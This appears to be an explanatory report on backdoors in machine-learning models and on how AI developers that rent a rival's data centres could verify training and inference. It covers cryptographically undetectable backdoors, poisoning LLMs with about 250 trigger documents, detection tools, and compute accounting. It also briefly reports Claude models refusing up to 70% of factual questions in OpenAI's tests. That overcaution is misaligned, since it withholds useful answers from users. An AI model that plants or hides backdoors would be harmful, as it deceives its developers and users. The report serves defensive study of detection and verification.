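The best-known theoretical result on backdoors comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can test the model on applications for which it knows the right answer. But the company is dishonest and keeps a secret key, which lets it slightly change any application so that the model gives the answer the company wants. It could sell this service to people who would otherwise not get a loan.

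The definition of "undetectable" compares the company's model with one from an honest training run. Imagine a test that examines a model and labels it either clean or suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test T that finishes in a practical amount of time,

|Pr[T calls the honest model suspicious] − Pr[T calls the backdoored model suspicious]| ≤ ε,

where ε is so small that it makes no practical difference. If someone gave the bank one of the two models at random, it could do barely better than guess which it had.

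Goldwasser and colleagues proved results for customers with different levels of access.

| What the customer can examine | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers only ("black-box") | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| The weights, design and training data ("white-box") | Random Fourier feature networks, with one hidden layer | Certain lattice problems are hard |
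| The weights, design and training data ("white-box") | Random ReLU networks, with one hidden layer | The planted clique problem is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. Lattice problems involve finding short distances in grids with many dimensions, and they underlie much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The planted clique problem is to find a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, but researchers have tried for decades to solve them efficiently without success.

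In the black-box result, the bank can't find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers without the key, however it chooses its questions. In the white-box result, the bank can inspect every weight, but the networks are far simpler than a language model. Their first layer consists of random numbers drawn from a known distribution, so the proof can specify exactly what a model without a backdoor would look like. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that ordinary trained models have no such known distribution.

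Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every practical test, but they did not establish how many real backdoors do. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

### Extensions to larger models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extended the white-box result to more complex models. The method relies on a form of cryptography that scrambles a program so thoroughly that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. This cryptography remains far too slow for practical use. The backdoor is also undetectable only if the honest model contains scrambled code too, and developers do not normally build models that way.

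*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that some networks with many layers can contain a backdoor that no test can reliably find, even with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed set of random numbers that compresses n inputs into m outputs, and the later layers must not exaggerate or flatten differences too much. The statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. If the layer compressed 10,000 numbers into 100, that bound would be about 0.1, and no test would be right more than about 55% of the time. Large language models train their first layer along with the rest, so the theorem does not cover them directly.

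Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor instead lets the person with the key find pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same, which could help someone slip an item past a filter. They also describe a weakness that the researchers Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in the 2022 white-box construction based on lattice problems. Someone without the key to that backdoor can efficiently find manipulations at least as powerful as the ones the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, even if it is undetectable.

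### Why the theorem fits a training service better than a landlord

In the bank's case, the dishonest company writes the training program, runs it and hands over the result, so the bank never sees an honest run. Anthropic, by contrast, writes its own program and chooses its own data, and a host such as Amazon supplies the machines. The host would have to tamper with a run that Anthropic could, at least in principle, repeat elsewhere.

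Whether a tenant could detect tampering depends mostly on who controls the random numbers. In the white-box proofs of 2022, the company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The 2026 construction likewise changes only how the first layer's random numbers are chosen. If the tenant generates and records these numbers itself, it can check whether the run used them.

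Goldwasser and colleagues note that formal checks of training could prevent backdoors when the provider supplies only computing power, as long as the customer can also trust the random numbers used. They consider the problem much harder when the provider supplies the expertise too. The theorem therefore applies more directly to businesses that ask a cloud company to train or customise a model for them than to Anthropic or OpenAI. Even so, inspecting the finished model may not be enough for a developer that rents machines, so it should also check how the model was made.

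### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A tenant may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose you want to add 37 and 55, one of the sums the program gets wrong. You pick a random number, such as 20, ask the program for 37 + 20 and 55 − 20, and then ask it to add the two results, 57 and 35. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time. If you repeat this 101 times with different random numbers and take the most common answer, it will be correct about 99% of the time. You never ask the program for 37 + 55, so it doesn't matter that someone has sabotaged that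 sum.

The method works because a simple rule connects the answer to one sum with the answers to others. The 2024 proofs cover problems whose true answers closely follow a linear or polynomial formula, and a class that includes shallow decision trees. No comparable rule connects a chatbot's answer about tax law to its answers to other questions chosen at random, so the method cannot yet clean a large language model.

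Further training may not remove a backdoor, because the 2022 paper proved that any neural network can be rewritten so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) concludes that when triggers are chosen at random, defending a model can be easier than learning its task from scratch, but is impossible for kinds of model complex enough to hide their own workings.

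### Experiments with poisoned training data

Experiments have mostly involved a weaker attacker, who can slip bad examples into the training data but doesn't control the machines. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This held even though the largest model trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough, and in a related test, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor.

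For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text, so a developer would be unlikely to find them by reading samples. Testing the finished model may not help either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned models kept their full abilities and almost never showed the planted behaviour without the trigger. Well-hidden backdoors aren't always reliable, though. In one test on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the trigger worked only about 1% to 3% of the time.

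*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. It assumed that the defender could inspect the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that search for triggers mathematically never found the planted one, but trying a long list of candidate words found it wherever the backdoor worked well.

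That success is less useful than it sounds, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. The list also contained about 24,000 random tokens, and they tested each one on about 150 prompts, for 3.6 million trials in all. Testing every pair of those tokens would take 86 billion trials. The study also found that some poisoned models were unusually easy to get to break their safety rules, even without the trigger, which is a useful warning sign, but no method found every backdoor.

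*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers some theoretical reassurance about backdoors planted by poisoning training data. A model with such a backdoor has to learn a rule for telling triggers from ordinary inputs. If it can learn that rule from poisoned examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

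This helps a tenant less than it would help a developer worried about the public web. The defender first has to collect examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part. The proof also assumes that the attacker can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. A host may have access to the weights or the random numbers, and the undetectable backdoors of 2022 and 2026 depend on controlling them.

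### Checking the files and repeating the work

The easiest check is to compare hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that attestation relies on. The tenant can hash its data, program and starting weights before sending them to the host, and later compare these hashes with those of the files in use. It can do the same with a finished model before and after moving it to an inference site.

A matching hash shows that a file was intact when it was checked, but not that the chips used that file or calculated correctly. If the host controls the software that computes the hash, the tenant can't fully trust the result, though it can copy a saved model to another site and hash it there. Protected hardware is meant to solve these problems, but researchers with physical access to it have broken its integrity guarantees.

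A tenant can check the calculations by repeating some of them on machines it trusts more. It starts from one saved checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next, and compares its result with the saved one. Repeating a random 1% of the run would take about 1% more computing. The tenant would have only a 1% chance of catching tampering confined to one stretch between checkpoints, but a 63% chance if the tampering affected 100 stretches and a 95% chance if it affected 300.

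Spot checks are therefore better at finding persistent interference than at finding a single change. They may work reasonably well against poisoned data, because Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples over a number of steps before it learns the backdoor. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used repetition to study faulty hardware, running the same training on healthy and unhealthy machines and comparing the results. The errors came at irregular intervals and followed different patterns on different machines, so a short test could easily have missed them.

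### Why honest chips disagree

Repeating work on another type of chip usually gives slightly different numbers, because computers round their results and different chips add numbers in a different order. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Training involves so many additions that these small differences grow until the two models have visibly different weights. Their hashes then don't match, even though nobody has tampered with either model.

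Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to reproduce a small model's training exactly on different chips. The company doing the training calculates with more digits than the final model needs, rounds the results and logs which way it rounded those near a rounding boundary. An auditor repeats the training on different chips and follows the log whenever its own result falls near a boundary. If both are honest, they end up with identical weights.

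If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare earlier checkpoints. Each comparison halves the stretch of training in which the disagreement must have started, so 1,000 checkpoints require only about ten comparisons. The auditor can then show a court which stretch went wrong, and a judge has to repeat only that part of the training.

The method gave exact matches across three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with this method, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary training. The language model's log took up about 18 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens. At that rate, a training run on 10 trillion tokens would produce about 350 petabytes of logs, and a frontier model would produce more because it does more calculations per token.

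A full audit would also more than double the computing bill, at a time when chips are scarce. Srivastava and colleagues leave the problem of training across many machines to future work. If a tenant can repeat its work on the same type of chip, with software that fixes the order of the calculations, it may not need the rounding log. Spot checks on matching hardware are therefore more realistic, though the tenant has to find matching chips at a host it trusts more than its rival.

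### Checking the answers

Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, developed DiFR, a check for inference that takes less computation. A language model normally chooses each token partly at random. If the host's machines and the tenant's checking machine use the same starting number for this choice, they should nearly always choose the same token. In the researchers' experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. The checking machine scores how far each mismatched token is from the one it would have chosen, then averages the scores over many tokens.

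| Check | What it detected | How much it needed |
|---|---|---|
| DiFR on tokens | Weights compressed to 4 bits | About 300 tokens |
| DiFR on tokens | Less precise storage of intermediate results | About 1,000–5,000 tokens |
| DiFR on internal values | Weights compressed to 4 bits | As few as 2 tokens |
| Verifiable training | Any difference in the trained weights | A full repeat of the training |

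The version that compares internal values needs far fewer tokens, but it requires the host's machines to record extra data. It also shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model generated it, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions where security matters most.

Differences between chips limit this method too. With Qwen3-30B, the largest model in the study, the researchers accepted answers from two types of Nvidia GPU as honest. Checks on tokens still found major changes, but the standard score could no longer reliably detect the smallest ones, such as a slight increase in randomness. The score did detect these reliably when the host and the checker used the same type of GPU and the same software. The researchers did not test Amazon's or Google's chips, or speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference.

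Anthropic could use DiFR to check Claude because it has the model's weights, which the check requires and outside customers lack. Checking 10,000 tokens from every group of eight GPUs at Colossus 1 would mean processing about 275 million tokens, which would cost less than $3,000 at $10 per million. Regular checks should reveal a host that consistently served a worse version of the model.

A tenant would be much less likely to catch a host that altered only a few chosen answers. Comparing the hosted model with the tenant's own copy also wouldn't reveal a backdoor planted during training, because both would contain it.

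Cryptographic proofs could in principle verify every answer without repeating the computation, but they are far too slow. At the speeds Karvonen and colleagues cite for a 13-billion-parameter model, a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days to process.

### From the laboratory to a rival's data centre

The theorems prove that a customer can't always find a backdoor by examining a finished model, but no one has proved this for a frontier language model trained in the usual way. The experiments show that a small amount of bad data can plant a backdoor in a modest-sized model and that current detection methods miss some backdoors. In all these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and none of them had to do it inside a working cluster while another company's engineers monitored the run. We therefore can't tell from this research how likely a real host would be to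 try to plant a backdoor or to succeed.

A tenant's ability to detect tampering depends heavily on what it runs on the rival's hardware. At Colossus 1, where Anthropic mainly serves finished models, it can compare the weights and answers with those of its own copy. Tampering during training is a greater concern at Amazon, Anthropic's primary training partner, because it could affect the copy Anthropic would use for comparison. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said publicly whether it repeats parts of its training elsewhere or compares answers from hosted models with those from its own copies.

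## Whether hosting a rival could help developers verify each other

If AI developers agreed to limit something, such as the size of their training runs, each would want to know whether the others were complying. Checking each other's compliance in this way is called mutual verification. The access that makes a rival host dangerous could also help with this, because a company that runs a competitor's machines already has some of the evidence.

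Such limits came under active discussion in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk publicly agreed the same day, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Hosting contracts connect the four leaders' companies, with SpaceX hosting Anthropic and Google, and Google hosting Anthropic and OpenAI.

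### What a host sees without reading its tenant's data

A host has to record which chips a tenant rented and for how long so it can send a bill. It also measures power use and network traffic to keep the site running. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) read the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed people in the industry to find out what hosts record.

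| Kind of record | Examples | Do hosts collect it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the tenant could have done |
| Whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | How busy the machines are and whether they work together |
| Single machines | How hard each chip and its memory work | Some do | Roughly how much computing the tenant did |
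| Contents | Program code, data, settings | Not normally | Which model the tenant trained or ran, and on what |

A host can often guess the type of work from these records. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. An inference service, by contrast, exchanges data with its users all day. In one study they cite, a program used readings from individual machines to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy.

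Training and inference would be harder to tell apart from outside in a working data centre than in such studies, where the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. A customer with something to hide would be less cooperative. Training runs also include more inference than they did in 2024, which makes the two look more alike.

Even a 5% error rate could be too high for making accusations. Suppose a host monitors 1,000 large jobs, ten of which break an agreed rule, and its program classifies 95% of each kind correctly. The program would catch nine or ten violations but also flag about 50 compliant jobs, so about five out of six accusations would be false.

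The power readings also have to cover the right machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a data centre's total power use reveals little if other power-hungry work shares the site. An outside inspector would have this problem at Colossus II, where SpaceX trains Grok 5 in the same complex that serves Anthropic, but SpaceX can measure each part of the site separately.

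### The most that one site could train in a month

A host can use its billing records to estimate the largest training run its tenant could have carried out. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. It requires knowing how many chips the tenant has, how fast they are, what share of that speed a real job achieves, and how long the tenant has them.

For Colossus 1 over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the calculation is:

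220,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations

An operation is a single multiplication or addition. The calculation treats every chip as an H100 and assumes that they all work on one training run for the whole month. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and the calculation assumes that the run achieves 40% of that speed, which is typical when training is well run.

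The result is a rough ceiling. The site's faster GB200 chips would raise it by a little over a tenth, and training at 8-bit precision could nearly double it. But if Anthropic achieved only the 11% that SpaceX reportedly managed, the total would be about 0.6 × 10²⁶. Anthropic's training there is probably far below any of these figures, since it reportedly uses the site for inference.

SpaceX could use the ceiling to rule out some breaches of an agreed compute limit. At this rate, Colossus 1 would need about four and a half months to reach 10²⁷ operations. If developers had agreed to stay below that level, SpaceX could be fairly confident that Anthropic had not exceeded it in a single month using Colossus 1 alone. SpaceX could not be as confident about a limit of 10²⁶, which the site could reach in 13 days. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs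 above that level.

Some researchers think such totals are too crude for a serious agreement. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between hostile states, argues that the totals reveal little about whether a developer is following most of the rules governments might want. A model trained for medical research could have the same total as one trained for hacking.

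### Designs for checking developers

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for governments to check which models companies or other governments have trained. Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind built in 2022. Training a helpful model and training a dangerous one need the same hardware and may differ only in code and data, so counting chips is not enough to tell them apart.

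In Shavit's design, software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a full record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector picks chips at random and asks the developer to show which run produced each snapshot. The two sides confirm the answer by repeating parts of the training under conditions that keep the model secret. Governments also track chips from the factory, so that nobody can stockpile them secretly.

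Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems, and nobody has built the whole system. In 2023, developers already had hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and they have bought millions more chips since. But the plan needs few inspections, because random sampling is good at detecting large violations. If a tenth of a percent of records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were.

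Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies, as hosts, should protect their customers' models, keep records of how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers report, and cut off those who break the law. Banks already do something similar when they check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Heim and colleagues' proposal is the closest to the situation in Memphis, but the host would act for a government under legal duties. They noted that competition regulators were already examining the ties between cloud companies and AI developers, and left a detailed analysis of the competition problem to others.

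*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers agreements between states and draws on 18 interviews with experts. It divides verification into four questions: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether there are undeclared data centres. A scheme is only about as reliable as its weakest answer to these questions, because a cheat would exploit that weakness.

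A rival host could help most with detecting undeclared work, but only at its own site. It can compare the computing a tenant declares with the hours and power the tenant used. It has no special way to find data centres elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of gathering evidence: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure things like power, protected whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The methods that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect most of the technical methods to remain unreliable until engineers have built the devices and tried hard to defeat them.

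### Hiding the weights also hides the work

A developer using a rival's hardware wants the machines to reveal as little as possible, while anyone verifying its activity wants to see what the machines are doing. For example, Nvidia's confidential computing mode turns off performance counters that, according to Heim and colleagues, are among the best ways to measure how much computing a chip has done.

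With confidential mode on, SpaceX would still know how many chips Anthropic was using and how much power they drew, but not which model they were running. Turning the mode off might let SpaceX answer every question about a training run, but only by giving it enough access to read the data and copy the model.

Attestation is a possible compromise. So far it has served to convince a tenant that a machine is safe for its weights, but it could also convince a host that the tenant's work has one particular property. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives as examples the claims that a group of chips does only inference, or that the model running on it has passed certain safety tests.

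Suppose Anthropic and SpaceX want to confirm that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations. They agree on a small program that counts the operations and outputs only yes or no. Both companies read its code beforehand. Anthropic runs the program inside the protected area, where the program has access to the training run but SpaceX doesn't. The hardware then signs the answer together with the program's fingerprint, so SpaceX knows that the answer came from the agreed program.

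Each answer gives SpaceX at most one bit of information. A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so SpaceX could never reconstruct the weights from a reasonable number of answers. But a single bit can still be commercially valuable. If the question were whether Anthropic had started a very large training run, SpaceX could infer from a yes that a new model was coming. The companies would have to choose their questions with that in mind, and probably delay some answers.

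Researchers have not shown that this works for frontier training. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and that methods for checking training were less developed than methods for testing finished models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that protected hardware suits small checks on one GPU better than whole training runs. It relies partly on older sources for the claim that the protection can't cover several GPUs, which is no longer true. The conclusion still seems right, because no one has publicly tested the protection in a large training run across many servers.

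Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough for governments to rely on. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Replacing flawed chips would be expensive, since four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs Nvidia sold in 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

The strongest laboratory attacks on attestation require physical access to the machine, which SpaceX has at Memphis and Anthropic presumably does not. SpaceX could therefore trust a signed answer from the machines Anthropic uses more than a government could trust one from a company that owns its chips. But this doesn't protect Anthropic from SpaceX, and it doesn't help a regulator, who couldn't be sure that SpaceX hadn't altered the evidence against its competitor.

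### What researchers have built

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the most advanced working example, a test of a finished model. The team ran secret safety questions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without showing Google the questions or giving the testers the model's weights. The questions, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. AVERI, an independent institute for checking AI, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

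Both sides sent their material into a protected machine with one H100 in Google's cloud. Each first checked a signed report of the software on the machine, then reviewed the other's code with the secret parts blacked out. The machine would run nothing until both had approved it. In this design, the only special power of whoever sets up the machine is to switch it off.

This goes well beyond a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, which used GPT-2, a small public model, and five sample questions. Trask and colleagues believe theirs is the first test of this kind to protect both a company's frontier-class model and another organisation's private questions. They found that legal agreements and code review now limit such tests more than computing costs do.

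The test still required a good deal of trust in Google. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on the machine. The testers were not Google's competitors, and two rivals would probably want someone else to verify the machine. The model was also small enough for a single GPU, while a frontier model would need many protected GPUs working together.

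Smaller prototypes address other parts of the problem. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a protected machine for two parties who distrust each other. The parties agree on a fixed list of what each will submit, and both check the machine against it before sending anything. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a confidential AI service can send its provider a report about a user, but the user receives an identical copy and the stated reason for sending it. A similar rule would let a tenant see exactly what its host had learned.

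*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to check a data centre's traffic without any chip that both sides have to trust. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would send an auditor a hash, or fingerprint, of everything that passes. The auditor can't read the traffic from the hashes, but can later choose some of them at random and ask the operator to bring the original data to a secure facility, where a program checks whether the declared work produced that traffic. A simple optical part splits the light in the auditor's cable, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave.

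The device was still a design in June 2026. Cankaya and colleagues estimated that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration version. The plan also needs guards or cameras to make sure no other connection leaves the building, and at a rival's site those would normally belong to the host.

| Proposal | Who checks whom | What the check would show | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
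| Shavit | Governments check companies and each other | No large training run broke the rules | A design |
| Heim and colleagues | Hosts check customers on behalf of a government | How much computing a customer used, and roughly for what | The hosts' ordinary records |
| Baker and colleagues | States check each other | Large-scale training and use followed agreed rules | Some chip features and ways of using staff reports; many devices not built |
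| Cankaya and colleagues | An auditor checks a data centre's operator | Declared work accounts for the traffic in and out | A design |
| Trask and colleagues | Outside testers check a developer's model | How the model answers secret questions | A live test on one GPU |

In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of talent and money.

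### Rivals as each other's inspectors

Nobody appears to have proposed that competing AI developers host each other to check compliance. The idea is an inference from work on governments, auditors and cloud companies. Shavit suggests that reports on large training runs could build confidence between competitors, but not that competitors should run each other's machines. Participants in online discussions have also suggested that developers monitor their most sensitive work with each other's models, run on a third party's servers.

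Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the nearest published plan, in which the United States and China would move almost all their AI chips into licensed data centres and let each other's auditors inspect them. Each country would keep control of its own machines. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

Hosting a rival would give a developer earlier warning of violations than occasional inspections would. SpaceX could see within hours if Anthropic's machines in Memphis stopped exchanging traffic with users and began working together at a steady load. Baker and colleagues expect a cloud company to notice a violation on its own machines sooner than an international inspector would. If the company fails to report a violation, they suggest treating that as a sign that it might be involved.

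Companies that depend on each other may also have more reason to keep an agreement. Lawfare argues that collaboration between AI developers can give each a stake in the others' commitment to safety. Anthropic already depends on SpaceX for computing power, and SpaceX depends on Anthropic for revenue. A host can also act on a violation it finds by suspending the customer's account, as cloud companies routinely do, while an inspector without that power can only report it.

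The most obvious weakness is that none of the main hosting arrangements known in late 2026 is reciprocal. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on SpaceX's hardware but does not host SpaceX in return. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a better model because each side learned about the other and accepted the same intrusion. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements.

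One-way checks could make an agreement less attractive to the tenant. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a mathematical model of two companies whose technology becomes more likely to cause a disaster as they improve it. If they can monitor each other precisely enough, both eventually stop, but each wants to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. SpaceX could confirm that Anthropic's machines in Memphis were idle, but Anthropic would have no comparable way to check Grok's, so it would have to stop first and trust Musk to follow.

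A host also sees only its own site. Anthropic has three other large hosts, so a month of low use in Memphis would not show what it is training on Amazon's chips. The four hosts could combine their records, but four competitors would then know almost exactly how much computing Anthropic had. It would be safer for each host to send its figures to a regulator, as in the scheme Heim and colleagues propose.

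The host's honesty is a harder problem. SpaceX competes with Anthropic, so it could gain from accusing Anthropic of a violation or from describing an ambiguous reading as one. But it also expects about $37 billion a year from Anthropic for hosting, so it could gain from ignoring a real violation. These motives don't cancel out, and an outsider couldn't tell which of them had shaped a report. Hosts could also use the checks to gather intelligence. Friedman makes this objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, pointing out that each side has to trust the other not to exploit its inspections.

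A host could abuse the power to halt a tenant's work in the same way. Musk has already claimed a right to take computing power back from a customer whose AI harms humanity, and an agreement on safety limits could give him a more respectable reason to do so. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. That would help with emergency shutdowns, but SpaceX could still end its contracts on 90 days' notice without alleging wrongdoing.

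On balance, a rival host would be useful for supplying evidence about its tenant but poorly suited to judging that evidence. It can provide simple records that the tenant would find hard to falsify, such as chip counts and hours of use. Someone without a stake in either company should interpret these records, compare them with records from other sites and decide what to do.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

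Rival developers have checked each other's models without sharing hardware. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so the tests could run properly.

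Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than Claude to help with harmful requests, but judged that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. The refusals reduced the number of false answers but made the models less useful.

This shows that competitors can find and publish faults in each other's models without an obvious dispute over fairness. But verifying a limit on training would be much harder. The companies used ordinary customer connections, so neither had to reveal its weights, and both chose models they had already released. Neither learned what the other was training.

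The exercise also depended on goodwill. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's wider access to Claude shortly after the testing. A binding agreement would need to guarantee access even during a dispute between the companies.

### The limits set by competition law

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals, even those the rivals believe are in the public interest. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They want to represent other subscribers across the country.

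Huamani explains that the plaintiffs object to companies slowing their work together for safety reasons, but not to one company doing so alone. They cite the public replies to Amodei's essay and a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A public exchange of support is weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed document or a secret meeting.

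Mutual verification could strengthen a case of this kind. Companies that secretly agree to limit production need a way to catch members who cheat, and a system that lets each developer see how much its rivals are training would work well for that. An ordinary hosting contract doesn't raise the same problem because it is a sale of services. But if SpaceX began using its records to confirm that Anthropic was keeping to an agreed slowdown, a court might see those records as part of the agreement.

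Amodei anticipated the difficulty in his essay, which asked the US government to mediate talks between developers, "or at least enable" them, by granting a narrow waiver from competition law. Altman thought safety work need not wait for a waiver. Each may be right about a different kind of work. The joint tests of 2025 did not limit what either company could build or sell, so they carried much less legal risk than an agreement to train more slowly would.

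Regulators could also help without granting a waiver, by issuing guidance on which safety information developers may share. In 2000 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce American competition law, published guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies accepted that it can benefit consumers, according to Lawfare. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. New guidance would not necessarily stop private lawsuits like the one in California, because regulators' advice does not bind the courts.

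A law requiring every host to report large training runs to the government would avoid much of this trouble, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than an agreement among themselves. The plaintiffs say they don't object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The 2023 executive order called for a narrower rule, under which American cloud companies would report when foreign customers trained highly capable models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
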